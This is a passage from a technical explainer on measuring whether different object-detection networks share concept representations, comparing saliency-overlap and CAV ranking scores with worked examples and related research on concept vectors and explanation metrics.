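Whether the Pearson result is misleading depends on what the first four photographs show. If they show no head, their order is probably noise, and ignoring it does no harm. But if they show distant or half-hidden heads, which matter a great deal to a driving system, the networks disagree about the cases of interest, and the score of 0.998 does not reflect that disagreement.

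The Spearman correlation can also be higher than the Pearson correlation. If the cosines are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in one network and 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.90 in the other, the order is identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.76 because the second network's values rise along a steep curve.

Spearman correlation can be low for a rare concept even when two networks detect it equally well, because most of the ranks belong to images without the concept. Suppose a quarter of the test images contain the concept, and both networks rank all of these above all the others, but the order within each group is unrelated between the networks. The Spearman correlation is then only about 0.56, and it drops to 0.27 if a tenth of the images contain the concept. (For a fraction *p* of images with the concept, it is approximately 3*p*(1 − *p*).) The Pearson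 correlation could be close to 1 in the same situation if the gap between the groups is wide.

Mikriukov and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because they wanted the measure to reflect how the activations lie relative to the concept vector as well as the order of the images. They regard Spearman correlation as a valid alternative, and computing both takes very little computation. If the two differ a lot, a scatter plot of the two series will usually show whether the cause is a few extreme images, a curved relation or many irrelevant images. Other rank metrics use only the images at the top of each list.

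### Results across the depth of three detectors

Mikriukov and colleagues applied the ranking score to the same three detectors as the overlap score. They used three body concepts ("head", "torso" and "legs") from MS COCO and four face concepts ("hair", "upper face", "lower face" and "neck") from CelebA. They tested both sets on 200 photographs randomly sampled from MS COCO. They published the scores as shaded grids without printed values, so readers can see where similarity is high or low but can't calculate the differences.

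For SSD and YOLOv5s, they compared every convolutional layer in one network with every one in the other, for a total of 21 × 55 = 1,155 pairs. The highest scores lie along the diagonal of the grid of layer pairs. For example, a layer a third of the way through SSD tends to resemble a layer a third of the way through YOLOv5s, even though YOLOv5s has far more layers. The researchers conclude that similarity depends mainly on relative depth, and that a few evenly spaced layers are enough to compare whole networks. They used eleven layers per network for the remaining comparisons (their text mentions ten, but their list has eleven), which leaves 121 pairs.

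Face concepts scored higher than body concepts for the same pairs of networks, and their scores stayed high over a wider range of layers. Mikriukov and colleagues think this is because face concepts are less abstract and the networks represent them more effectively. Both sets of concepts used the same test images but different example images. Each face example contained one image patch from a collection of similar portraits, whereas each body example contained one to five patches from photographs of people in varied poses. More uniform examples could produce cleaner CAVs, and hence higher scores, even if the networks represented both kinds of concept equally well.

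MobileNetV3, the backbone of Faster R-CNN, behaved differently from the other two. Its similarity to both YOLOv5s and SSD is concentrated in two separate regions, layers 0 to 3 and layers 5 to 8. The researchers suggest that MobileNetV3 captures the same information at the beginning and again in the middle. They attribute this to the network's building units, called inverted residual blocks, which they think pass the concepts along efficiently. This explanation would also fit their observation that similarity declines less in the deeper layers of Faster R-CNN, but they did not test it by changing the blocks. The grids also average over concepts, so separate grids for each concept would be needed to show whether every concept is strong in both regions, or whether some account for the early region and others for the later one.

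The rule about relative depth describes SSD and YOLOv5s well, but for MobileNetV3, an analyst who compared only layers at equal depth could miss one of the two regions.

Two layers may score low because one of them lacks a usable direction for the concept, rather than because they arrange images differently. That layer's CAV is then poor, and the cosines computed from it are mostly noise. For a concept such as "torso", this is most likely in early layers, which tend to encode colours and textures. The ranking score does not reveal this problem, so analysts should check the quality of both CAVs before they interpret a low value.

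Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, propose a suitable check. They train the CAV for one concept several times under different starting conditions and multiply two quantities:

stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the classifiers' average F1 score, which penalises both missed examples and false alarms. Consistency is the average cosine between all pairs of CAVs from the repeated runs. An F1 score of 0.9 and an average cosine of 0.8 would give a stability of 0.72. If one of the two layers being compared had a stability of 0.2 for "torso", a low ranking score between them would be weak evidence about whether the networks share the concept.

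### Concept examples from one of the networks compared

Labelled examples of concepts such as "torso" are scarce, so Mikriukov and colleagues made their own. They mined concepts from YOLOv5s with ICE, the factorisation method behind the overlap score, and used the concept masks to cut patches out of photographs. The patches for "legs", "head" and "torso", 100 of each, came from three different layers of YOLOv5s, and all four face concepts came from a fourth layer. For the body concepts, they pasted the patches at slightly varied sizes onto a 640 by 480 pixel canvas of random noise.

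YOLOv5s is also one of the three networks being compared. "Head" in this experiment therefore means a region where a certain concept was active inside YOLOv5s, and which a person then recognised as a head. If SSD had learned a single concept for head and shoulders together, the researchers would not have tested it. They would have looked for the direction in SSD that best reproduced the division made by YOLOv5s. Because the concepts were selected from YOLOv5s, a concept shared only by SSD and Faster R-CNN would never enter the comparison.

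This could raise or lower the scores. YOLOv5s probably has a cleaner direction for its own concepts than the other networks do, and a noisy CAV in the other network would lower the correlation. But restricting the concepts to easily recognisable parts of a person could raise the scores for all pairs. The effect on the results for SSD and Faster R-CNN may be somewhat different, because neither network supplied the examples.

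The stability paper by Mikriukov and colleagues describes a similar collection of mined patches as independent of the model once a person has checked it, and therefore reusable for other networks. This is true in that any network can process the patches, but the manual check does not change where the patches begin and end or which concepts were mined from the original network.

Using examples labelled by people avoids the problem. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) trained concept vectors for an SSD and a Faster R-CNN detector on Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. Neither detector had trained on Broden. Without suitable labels, one could mine patches from each of the two networks in turn and calculate the ranking score with each set. If the two scores differ, the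 published figure should be a range.

### What is lost by averaging over positions

A CAV can have one weight per channel or a separate weight for every channel at every grid position. The ranking score uses the first kind, the pooled version. In their stability paper, Mikriukov and colleagues tested six CNNs and found that pooled CAVs can be more stable.

A position-sensitive CAV can also pick up features that depend on the layout of the example pictures. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found that CAVs for "building" in the image classifier ResNet-50 frequently relied on the upper corners of the picture. They suspect that the CAVs used the corners to detect sky, and hence whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Pooled CAVs did this much less and relied more often on the buildings themselves. For "horse" and "dog", pooling made little difference to which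 parts of the picture the CAVs relied on.

Because of pooling, the ranking score cannot distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. In a layer with four positions, activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as 2, 2, 2 and 2. A small, clear head can therefore get the same concept score as a faint texture spread over the whole picture. An object that fills more of the grid also contributes more to the average, so two networks may rank photographs for "head" in the same order largely because both respond more to people closer to the camera.

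An analyst can recover the location afterwards, because averaging and multiplying by the CAV can be done in either order. If the layer has *P* positions with activations *a*₁ to *a*ₚ, and *x* is their average, then

*v* · *x* = (1/*P*) × [*v* · *a*₁ + *v* · *a*₂ + … + *v* · *a*ₚ].

The terms on the right, arranged in their grid, form a concept saliency map whose values add up exactly to the score before it is divided by the vectors' lengths. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues construct their concept maps this way and spread the classifier's offset evenly over the positions. If two networks rank photographs alike, but the maps show that one responds to wheels and the other to the road beneath them, the analyst will know that the high correlation does not reflect a shared concept.

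Motzkus and colleagues trace only the positive evidence, the part that contributes to a detection, back to individual pixels. They then calculate what share of it falls inside a human-drawn outline of the concept. This gives a number, whereas the maps alone would have to be judged by eye. However, a low share can mean that the network finds useful evidence for the concept outside the outline.

To deal with differences in object size, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest taking the highest activation in each channel instead of the average. The pooled value then stays the same when an object moves or grows, as long as the channel's peak response doesn't change. They expect this to work well but did not test it, and one drawback is that a single stray activation can determine the value. A simpler check is to group the test images by object size and calculate the correlation within each group.

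### Concepts that appear together

Cars are usually on roads, so if one network's CAV responds to cars and the other's responds to roads, both will rank the same photographs near the top. Suppose 90 of 200 photographs show a car on a road, 90 show neither, 10 show only a car and 10 show only a road. If each network gives a high concept score when its feature is present and a low one when it is absent, the correlation is 0.8. The correlation would be 0 if the test set had 50 photographs of each kind.

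An experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggests that mistakes of this sort are common in CAVs. For each of 148 object concepts, they trained a classifier in ResNet-50 on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 more pictures without the concept that the classifier wrongly labelled as positive, and trained a second classifier to separate these from ordinary pictures without the concept. The second classifier's training data included no true examples, yet it detected the concept in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing.

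The CAVs of the two classifiers were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. By comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44. Part of the 0.62 may be due to the design, since the published procedure trains both classifiers against the same ordinary pictures. In a space with many dimensions, two vectors from a common point to unrelated points can easily have a cosine of about 0.5. The accuracies are therefore stronger evidence than the cosines. When the researchers sorted pictures by their cosine with the CAV for "car", the top ones showed whole street scenes with roads, vegetation and buildings.

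Most of this experiment used position-sensitive CAVs. The researchers report that pooled CAVs are generally better aligned with their concepts, so the problem may be milder for the ranking score. But pooling does not help separate two things that always appear in the same picture.

The three body concepts of Mikriukov and colleagues are an example, because heads, torsos and legs tend to appear together. A network could score well on all three by ranking photographs by how much of the picture a person fills. The ranking score compares only concepts with the same label, so it lacks the baseline that mismatched pairs provide for the overlap score. Correlating "head" in one network with "legs" in the other would be an easy way to add one. If this gave 0.75 and the correlation for "head" in both networks was 0.80, very little of the agreement would be specific to heads.

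As with the overlap score, the best remedy is a test set in which the concepts occur separately, such as cars in showrooms and roads without cars. The analyst should also check that each network ranks the pictures with cars above those without, because two CAVs that both respond to roads will still agree perfectly. For training, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues discuss adding difficult negative examples, which here would be pictures of empty roads, so that the classifier can no longer use the road to recognise cars.

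They also tried correcting the finished CAV by subtracting the part it shares with the vector *f* learned from the false alarms. If both vectors have length 1, the corrected vector is

*v* − (*f* · *v*) *f*.

With *v* = (0.8, 0.6) and *f* = (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 0.6). After the correction, roads and vegetation were much less prominent in pictures generated to activate the "car" vector as strongly as possible. The correction can also remove too much. A truck mistaken for a car shares wheels, windows and metal with real cars, and subtracting these would leave a poorer concept of a car.

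Analysts can also train the CAV on human-drawn outlines, so that its map has to match the region the object occupies. This made the CAV rely less on background, but it also changed which parts of the object it relied on. The usual CAV for "car" favoured wheels, while the one trained on outlines favoured shiny metal. Two analysts who use different training methods could therefore compare the same pair of networks on "car" and measure different things.

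### Variation from the random examples

Analysts usually draw the pictures without the concept at random, so another draw gives a somewhat different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random examples, *N*, grows. They kept the concept examples fixed and measured the CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries. Under mild assumptions about the activations, this sum falls approximately as 1/*N*. Going from 50 random examples to 200 would reduce the variance to about a quarter and the typical deviation to about half.

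Their experiments agree with the theory. For each value of *N* between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs on different random draws and calculated the variability, then repeated the procedure ten times. The variability fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N* for images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. The image networks included ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer. The rate of decline was similar throughout, but the starting level depended on the layer and on details of the training, so the same 200 random examples may be more than enough for one of the two networks in a comparison and too few for the other.

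Random variation in the CAVs usually lowers the ranking score. Suppose two networks have the same underlying concept scores, but independent noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in each measured series. The expected correlation is then 0.8 instead of 1. Random variation can also raise the score if both CAVs come from the same random pictures. If those pictures happen to include many beaches, both vectors will point away from beaches, and both networks will rank beach photographs low.

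Mikriukov and colleagues give one score per pair of layers and don't show how much it varies over repeated draws of the random pictures, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between neighbouring cells in their grids is noise. It would help to train two CAVs for the same layer on separate sets of random pictures and correlate their scores over the test images. If two CAVs from the same network correlate at only 0.8, a score of 0.75 between two networks is close to the highest one could expect. Using separate random pictures for each network would also prevent a peculiar draw from raising the score.

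Wenkmann and Garreau recommend two steps to make the vectors stable: using as many random examples as the budget allows, and replacing the classifier with a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the lowest variability for a given amount of computation. They also cite other researchers who measured it to be about 46 times faster than the usual classifier.

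More random examples do not stabilise every quantity that depends on a CAV. The TCAV score, which counts how often a small step along the CAV raises a network's score for a class, often stopped becoming steadier as *N* grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of that sensitivity. The same change alters a cosine only slightly, so the Pearson version of the ranking score should become steadier as *N* grows. Spearman correlation is affected a little more, since photographs with nearly equal cosines can swap places, but swapping two neighbours moves each by only one rank.

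The 1/*N* rule doesn't cover variation from the choice of concept examples, which Wenkmann and Garreau held fixed. They cite earlier work in which CAVs for one concept, learned from different image collections, had low cosine similarity. An analyst can include this variation by also redrawing the concept examples, or by repeating the comparison with examples from another collection. Even a stable vector can be wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated pictures to see what CAVs respond to. The pictures for difference-of-means vectors were typically indistinguishable from those for the usual classifier's vectors, which had picked up roads and vegetation along with cars.

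### Background in the concept vector

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether concept vectors depend on the scenery behind an object. They used seven networks and more than 50 concepts from two image collections. Their vectors differed from those in the ranking score because each one was used to classify every grid position as belonging to the concept or not. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and measured the IoU between the region the vector marked and the object's true outline.

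The table gives some of their results for vectors trained on ordinary photographs. Each number is the percentage by which the IoU on one kind of background differs from the IoU on arbitrary backgrounds, averaged over the seven networks.

| Concept | Machinery | Indoors | Road | Botanical garden | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −26.9 | −19.9 | −0.2 | −1.5 | +11.3 |
| Car | −27.5 | −17.8 | −6.8 | +1.8 | +10.9 |
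| Horse | −15.1 | −12.5 | −0.1 | +1.9 | +8.0 |
| Cat | −0.3 | +8.4 | +2.1 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Potted plant | −10.7 | +2.0 | +2.4 | −16.5 | +0.8 |
| Person | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.3 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

Some of these differences have causes other than bias in the vector. Machine rooms are full of edges and textures that make any object harder to outline, and they lowered the IoU for 19 of the 20 concepts in this collection. In a botanical garden, the vector may correctly mark the plants around a potted plant and still get a lower score. The contrast between cats, which score higher indoors, and horses, which score lower there, is stronger evidence of bias because it matches where people usually photograph these animals.

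Schwalbe and colleagues single out roads as an alarming case because a driving system has to recognise animals there, but the effect was small for most animals. In this type of test, the IoU for "red fox" was only 0.9% lower on roads, compared with 15.4% lower in front of machinery. The IoU for street signs was 9.7% lower on roads, where one would expect them to do well. "Person" was among the less sensitive concepts, which is mildly reassuring for the body parts in the 2023 comparison, although the researchers did not test those parts separately.

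Retraining gives better evidence that the original vectors partly encoded the background. New vectors trained on objects with randomised backgrounds pointed in clearly different directions from the originals. They also marked objects more accurately on mixed backgrounds, and lost little or no accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Pooled CAVs may well be more vulnerable than the vectors in this study. A vector that classifies individual positions is trained with background positions as negative examples, which should make it somewhat less sensitive to the scenery. A pooled CAV is trained on one average per picture, which mixes the object with the scenery.

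Mikriukov and colleagues partly avoided this in 2023 by placing their patches on random noise, which contains no fields or roads. But the test images were ordinary photographs, and a direction that separates heads from other patches on noise may work less well in a street scene. Their slides mention background images as an alternative. Randomly varied natural scenes would keep the examples closer to the test images without tying a concept to one kind of place.

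Schwalbe and colleagues tested this remedy with 1, 4, 8 and 32 new backgrounds per object and found that one was enough for a clear benefit. To avoid backgrounds that already contained the same kind of object, they discarded any for which an image classifier ranked that object's class among the five most likely.

If both CAVs respond to fields, they will still agree after the backgrounds of the test images are changed, because both networks receive the same edited pictures. The ranking score therefore reveals little about whether the CAVs depend on the background. A better test is how much the concept score of one object changes across backgrounds within a single network. With 20 foxes on ten backgrounds each, a good CAV for "fox" would give the ten versions of each fox nearly the same score. If the scores vary more between backgrounds than between pictures with and without a fox, the agreement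 between the two networks may be due to the backgrounds.

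## When do the two measures disagree about the same pair of networks?

The overlap score depends on where two concepts are active within each photograph. The ranking score depends on how a concept's share of a layer's response changes from one photograph to another. Two networks can match in one respect and differ in the other. The table lists what affects each score under the settings used by Mikriukov and colleagues.

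| Property | Overlap score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the concept in the photograph | Determines the score | No effect, because averaging removes it |
| Strength of the concept in one photograph relative to another | No effect, because each map gets its own scale | Determines the score |
| Strength of the layer's whole response to one photograph | No effect, for the same reason | No effect, because the cosine depends only on direction |
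| Multiplying all values by a positive number or adding a constant | No effect on the masks | No effect on the correlation |
| A curve that preserves order, such as squaring positive values | Changes the masks | Changes the Pearson correlation but not the Spearman correlation |
| Size of the active region | Changes both the highest possible score and the chance level | A larger region raises the average, but there are no outlines to match |
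| Choice of concepts | NMF finds them separately in each network, and the analyst matches them afterwards | The analyst chooses them and uses the same examples for both networks |
| Unit compared | A pair of concepts, one from each layer | A pair of layers, averaged over concepts |

Some differences between networks affect neither score. For example, one network may respond only faintly to every night-time photograph, while the other responds to them as strongly as to daylight scenes. The two measures also need different amounts of data. A single photograph is enough to calculate a rough overlap score, but the correlation between two series of only two cosines is always 1 or −1 (or undefined, if the cosines in either series are equal).

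### Two invented pairs of networks

A small invented layer can produce both kinds of disagreement. It has a two-by-two grid of positions and two channels. The first channel carries the concept and the second carries everything else, so the concept vector points along the first. Both networks use the same grid, and the maps need no enlargement.

In network A, the first channel has averages of 35, 16, 9 and 5 on four photographs, and the second has an average of 12 on each. The cosine for photograph 1 is 35/√(35² + 12²) = 35/37, or 0.95. The table compares network A with two versions of network B.

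| Photograph | Cosine in A | Wheels and windows: cosine in B | Wheels and windows: IoU | Heads: cosine in B | Heads: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| All four | | Correlation 1 | Mean 0 | Correlation −0.99 | Mean 1 |

In the wheel-and-window example, the photographs show cars at increasing distances, and the analyst trains a CAV for "car" in each network. Network A's CAV responds to wheels, which occupy the bottom row of the grid, and network B's responds to windows, which occupy the top row. Every car shows both, so the two networks rank the photographs in the same order, but their masks never overlap.

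The correlation is high because both layers register cars, and the overlap is low because they do so through different parts of the car. Adding a photograph that shows only one of those parts lowers the correlation. If a fifth photograph shows a car whose wheels are hidden by a hedge, with a cosine of 0 in network A and 0.80 in network B, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.35.

Two layers may have the same concepts even if the overlap between wheels and windows is 0. Network A may also have a direction for windows that the CAV for "car" does not use. If NMF finds that direction, the table of overlap scores will show a match between the two window concepts. The ranking score involves no such search, because each network has only one vector per label.

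In the head example, each photograph shows a head in the top left position of the grid, and both networks respond only there. Network A's values are 140, 64, 36 and 20, and network B's are the same numbers in reverse. Rescaling turns all eight maps into a 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere, so the masks are identical. But ranking the photographs by cosine gives opposite orders for the two networks. If the photographs run from frontal faces to the backs of heads, network A responds most to faces and network B to hair, a real difference that the overlap score does not detect.

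This result depends on rescaling each map separately. In the 2023 paper, Mikriukov and colleagues describe normalising the grid of each concept for an input image, and later normalising each mask between 0 and 1. This suggests that they rescale one map at a time, but they don't say where the minimum and maximum come from. If they came from the whole test set, the analyst would divide every map in the example by 140. At a threshold of 0.25, network A's mask would then be empty in photograph 4 and network B's in photograph 1. The mean IoU would be 0.5, which would give some sign of the difference.

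A variant of the head example does not depend on the rescaling. In this variant, the first channel averages 12 in every photograph in both networks, so the heads are equally strong throughout. Only the second channel varies, because network A responds strongly to foliage and network B to brickwork. Across four photographs with progressively more trees and less brick, it averages 5, 9, 16 and 35 in network A and 35, 16, 9 and 5 in network B. The cosines with the concept vector fall from 0.92 to 0.32 in network A and rise from 0.32 to 0.92 in network B, which gives a correlation of −0.94. The overlap score is the better guide here, since the networks differ only in how they respond to the scenery. The analyst could tell that the heads had nothing to do with the negative correlation because the dot product with the concept vector is 12 for every photograph.

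Complete reversals like these are unlikely in practice. The same problem is more likely to appear as a high overlap score with a correlation near 0.

### What the 2023 experiments can show about disagreement

Mikriukov and colleagues did not compute both scores for the same concepts on the same images, or correlate the two measures. For the face concepts, the overlap experiment used CelebA portraits, whereas the ranking experiment used MS COCO photographs and examples from YOLOv5s alone. "Background", one of the five concepts in the CelebA overlap comparison, had no counterpart in the ranking comparison.

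The two measures appear to agree about faces, but the ranking result does not independently confirm the overlap result. The overlap score gave clearer matches on CelebA than on MS COCO, and the ranking score was higher for face concepts than for body concepts. However, the researchers used the overlap results to choose the YOLOv5s layer from which they took the face examples for the ranking experiment.

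The measures seem to disagree about the depth at which layers match. The researchers concluded from the ranking results that layers resemble each other most at the same relative depth. But the layers that matched best by overlap on CelebA are at very different depths. On the researchers' scale, which numbers the eleven layers chosen from each network from 0 to 10, the best match is layer 3 in YOLOv5s and layer 9 in Faster R-CNN, while SSD's best layer falls between 5 and 6. Layer 9 is also outside both of the regions (0 to 3 and 5 to 8) where Faster R-CNN was most similar to the other two networks by the ranking score.

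This could be a real conflict between the measures, but it could equally be due to the different concepts and test images, or to the researchers choosing the best-matching layers by eye. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A direct comparison would take little computation. For a pair of layers with five mined concepts each, an analyst could run the same photographs through both networks and compute a saliency map for each concept. Masks made from the maps give the IoU, and averaging each map gives one score per photograph to correlate. The analyst could then plot overlap against correlation for all 25 pairs of concepts. If a pair has a high correlation but a low overlap, the concepts are probably things that appear in the same photographs but in different places, like wheels and windows. If a pair has a high overlap but a low correlation, the analyst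 could look at the photographs where the two networks' scores differ most.

### Comparing sets and comparing orders

The saliency-based measure compares sets of positions within a photograph, while the ranking-based measure compares series of whole photographs. One could swap the methods by correlating two saliency maps pixel by pixel, or by counting the photographs that appear in both networks' top ten.

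Researchers have studied this choice for explanations of single predictions. Many explanation methods give each input feature an importance value, such as how much an applicant's salary contributed to the refusal of a loan. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists about what makes two such explanations disagree. Of these, 21 said that explanations disagree if their top features differ, 18 if the top features are in a different order, and 16 if particular features of interest are in a different order relative to each other. All but one thought that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable.

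From these answers the researchers derived six metrics. Four of them can be applied to any two ordered lists:

- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists, divided by *k*.
- Rank agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists at the same position, divided by *k*.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the proportion of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.
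- Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation over all features.

The other two add the requirement that a feature's importance has the same sign in both explanations.

Suppose one network orders six photographs by "wheel" as a, b, c, d, e, f, and another orders them as c, a, b, f, e, d. The table shows the value of all four metrics for this example, with *k* = 3, alongside the value expected for two unrelated orders.

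| Metric | Calculation | Result | Unrelated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | a, b and c are in both top threes: 3/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | No photograph has the same position in both top threes: 0/3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 10 of the 15 pairs are in the same order | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 × 14/(6 × 35) | 0.6 | 0 |

The results range from complete agreement to none, depending on the comparison. Both networks find the same three photographs most wheel-like, but they order those three differently.

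The last column helps in interpreting published results. Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, using the top five features from each explanation. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other metrics. But any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and unrelated rankings would on average give a feature agreement of 0.71, a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5, a rank agreement of 0.14 and a rank correlation of 0. These different chance levels therefore explain at least part of the pattern. Large masks pose the same problem because they overlap a good deal by chance.

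The gap between agreement on which features matter most and agreement on their order was wider for text. The researchers compared explanations of a news article classifier using the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but feature agreement reached 0.61 for one pair, compared with about 0.25 for unrelated rankings.

For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that estimate importance by altering the input, scored larger patches of the image. They had a feature agreement of 0.95, a rank agreement of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The researchers suggest that patch size may explain the difference, but they compared different methods at each size, so the methods themselves may be responsible. They also point out that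 a list of the top *k* pixels means little, because a single pixel is not a meaningful feature. This is a good reason to compare concept saliency maps on the layer's own grid where the grids allow it, since the order of neighbouring pixels in an enlarged map comes mostly from interpolation.

### Agreement at the top and agreement throughout

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, keep agreement at the top of a list separate from agreement over the whole list. Their method ranks input features by how much each adds to what related features already tell about a model's output. To save computation, it can work on a reduced sample, and the researchers then check the result against the full sample with two quantities (among others):

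full-ranking disagreement = (1 − *τ*)/2

top-*K* disagreement = 1 − (features in both top-*K* lists) / (features in at least one of them)

Here *τ* is Kendall's correlation. If no features tie, it is the proportion of feature pairs in the same order minus the proportion in opposite orders, so the full-ranking disagreement is the proportion in opposite orders. This disagreement is 0 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. The fraction in the top-*K* formula is the Jaccard index, which is the same as the IoU of two masks. The method requires a separate tolerance for each quantity, which the analyst has to set before looking at the results.

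Two networks can agree on the top of a ranking but disagree about much of the rest. Suppose they rank 200 photographs by "bicycle", with the same ten at the top in the same order and the other 190 in unrelated orders. The top-10 disagreement is 0. But 17,955 of the 19,900 pairs of photographs lie entirely within the 190, and about half of those will be in opposite orders, so the full-ranking disagreement is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If only those ten photographs contain a bicycle, the top-10 result is the relevant one.

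The top-10 disagreement can also be high when the full rankings nearly agree. Suppose the networks rank all 200 photographs in the same order, except that the top ten in one network occupy places 11 to 20 in the other, and the next ten occupy places 1 to 10. The top-10 disagreement is then 1, the worst possible value, but only 100 pairs have changed order, so the full-ranking disagreement is 0.005. If the top twenty photographs all show bicycles and have nearly equal cosines, the top-10 result is an artefact of where the list was cut. A binarisation threshold can mislead in the same way, by separating pixels with nearly equal values.

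Pearson and Spearman correlation can give opposite results for the same numbers. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks so that different explanation methods would agree more about them. They included both correlations in the training objective because either can be low when the other is high. In one of their illustrations, Pearson is −0.83 and Spearman is 1.00. This is possible because the researchers rank features by the size of their importance, ignoring the sign, so a feature that counts strongly against a prediction ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it.

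Taking the absolute value makes sense for importance, but it would be a mistake in the ranking score. A photograph with a cosine of −0.9 lies in the direction opposite to the concept and belongs at the bottom of the list. An analyst who borrowed code that ranks by absolute value would place that photograph above one with a cosine of 0.5.

### Tests that depend only on the order of saliency values

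Some common tests of pixel saliency maps use only the order of the values. In a deletion test, the analyst covers the image piece by piece, from the highest saliency value to the lowest, and records the network's score for the original class after each step. If the important regions have the highest values, the score drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and sharpens it piece by piece in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

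Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed that deletion and insertion tests don't detect changes in saliency values that preserve their order. They made such changes to a saliency map for a photograph of a bird. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to sharply focused, but all had identical deletion and insertion results.

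The same kind of change has a large effect on masks. In the earlier example of the overlap score, network A's three-by-three map has four rescaled values above the threshold of 0.25: 0.6, 0.3, 1 and 0.4. Squaring every value in the map changes these four to 0.36, 0.09, 1 and 0.16, so only two remain above the threshold. The IoU between the original and squared maps is therefore 0.5, although their Spearman correlation is 1. The overlap score can indicate a substantial difference in location between two networks that encode a concept identically except that one has a steeper response.

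Gomez and colleagues propose a metric for such differences called Sparsity, which is a map's highest value divided by its mean after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In this example, Sparsity is 3.6 for the original map and 5.5 for the squared one. Reporting Sparsity for both networks alongside the overlap score would help readers judge whether a low score might come from a difference in sharpness.

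The researchers also tested whether saliency values are proportional to influence. They correlated the saliency value of each piece of an image with the change in the class score when they covered or revealed that piece. Across eleven methods and network designs on bird photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 for covering and from −0.12 to 0.04 for revealing. These results concern influence on the output, so they are not evidence against the overlap score, but they suggest caution in comparing pixel saliency maps by value.

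Both kinds of test also require the network to process images unlike those in its training data, which is a weakness. When the researchers plotted a network's internal representations, photographs with 40% of the image covered were already far from ordinary photographs. A drop in the class score may therefore partly reflect how unusual the image is. Blurring caused a smaller shift.

### Evidence from research on eye movements

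Eye-movement researchers have studied most thoroughly how the choice of metric changes a comparison of maps. "Saliency" has yet another meaning in their field. A saliency model predicts where people will look in a picture, and researchers test its predictions against fixations, the recorded points where people's eyes rest.

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) examined eight metrics on 300 images, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people. The table shows how four of these metrics score very simple predictions. SIM rescales each map to add up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values at every pixel, so it is close to an IoU without a threshold. CC is the Pearson correlation between the two maps across pixels. AUC is the probability that the predicted map has a higher value at a fixated point than at a random one.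 sAUC is the same, except that it takes the random points from fixations in other images.

| Prediction | SIM | CC | AUC | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth spot in the centre, the same for every image | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fixations of one other person | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fixations from a different image | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Uniform map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

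As a predictor of where people look in an image, a spot in the centre scores higher than another person's fixations on SIM, but lower on the other three metrics. It scores higher on SIM because one person's fixations cover only a few places, and SIM heavily penalises a map for missing regions where others looked.

The row for a different image is a version of the control that the overlap experiment on CelebA lacked. People tend to look near the centre whatever the image shows, so this common layout accounts for a large part of the AUC score. The sAUC metric removes this part, and the central spot's score drops to almost exactly the chance level of 0.5.

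The researchers then ranked the models on a public benchmark by each metric and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings. For SIM, CC, AUC and two further metrics, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.98. The sAUC ranking differed from these because sAUC penalises models that predict more fixations near the centre. The rankings by KL divergence and information gain, two metrics based on information theory, also differed. A predicted value of zero means that nobody will look at that point, so both metrics penalise a model heavily if even one fixation falls there.

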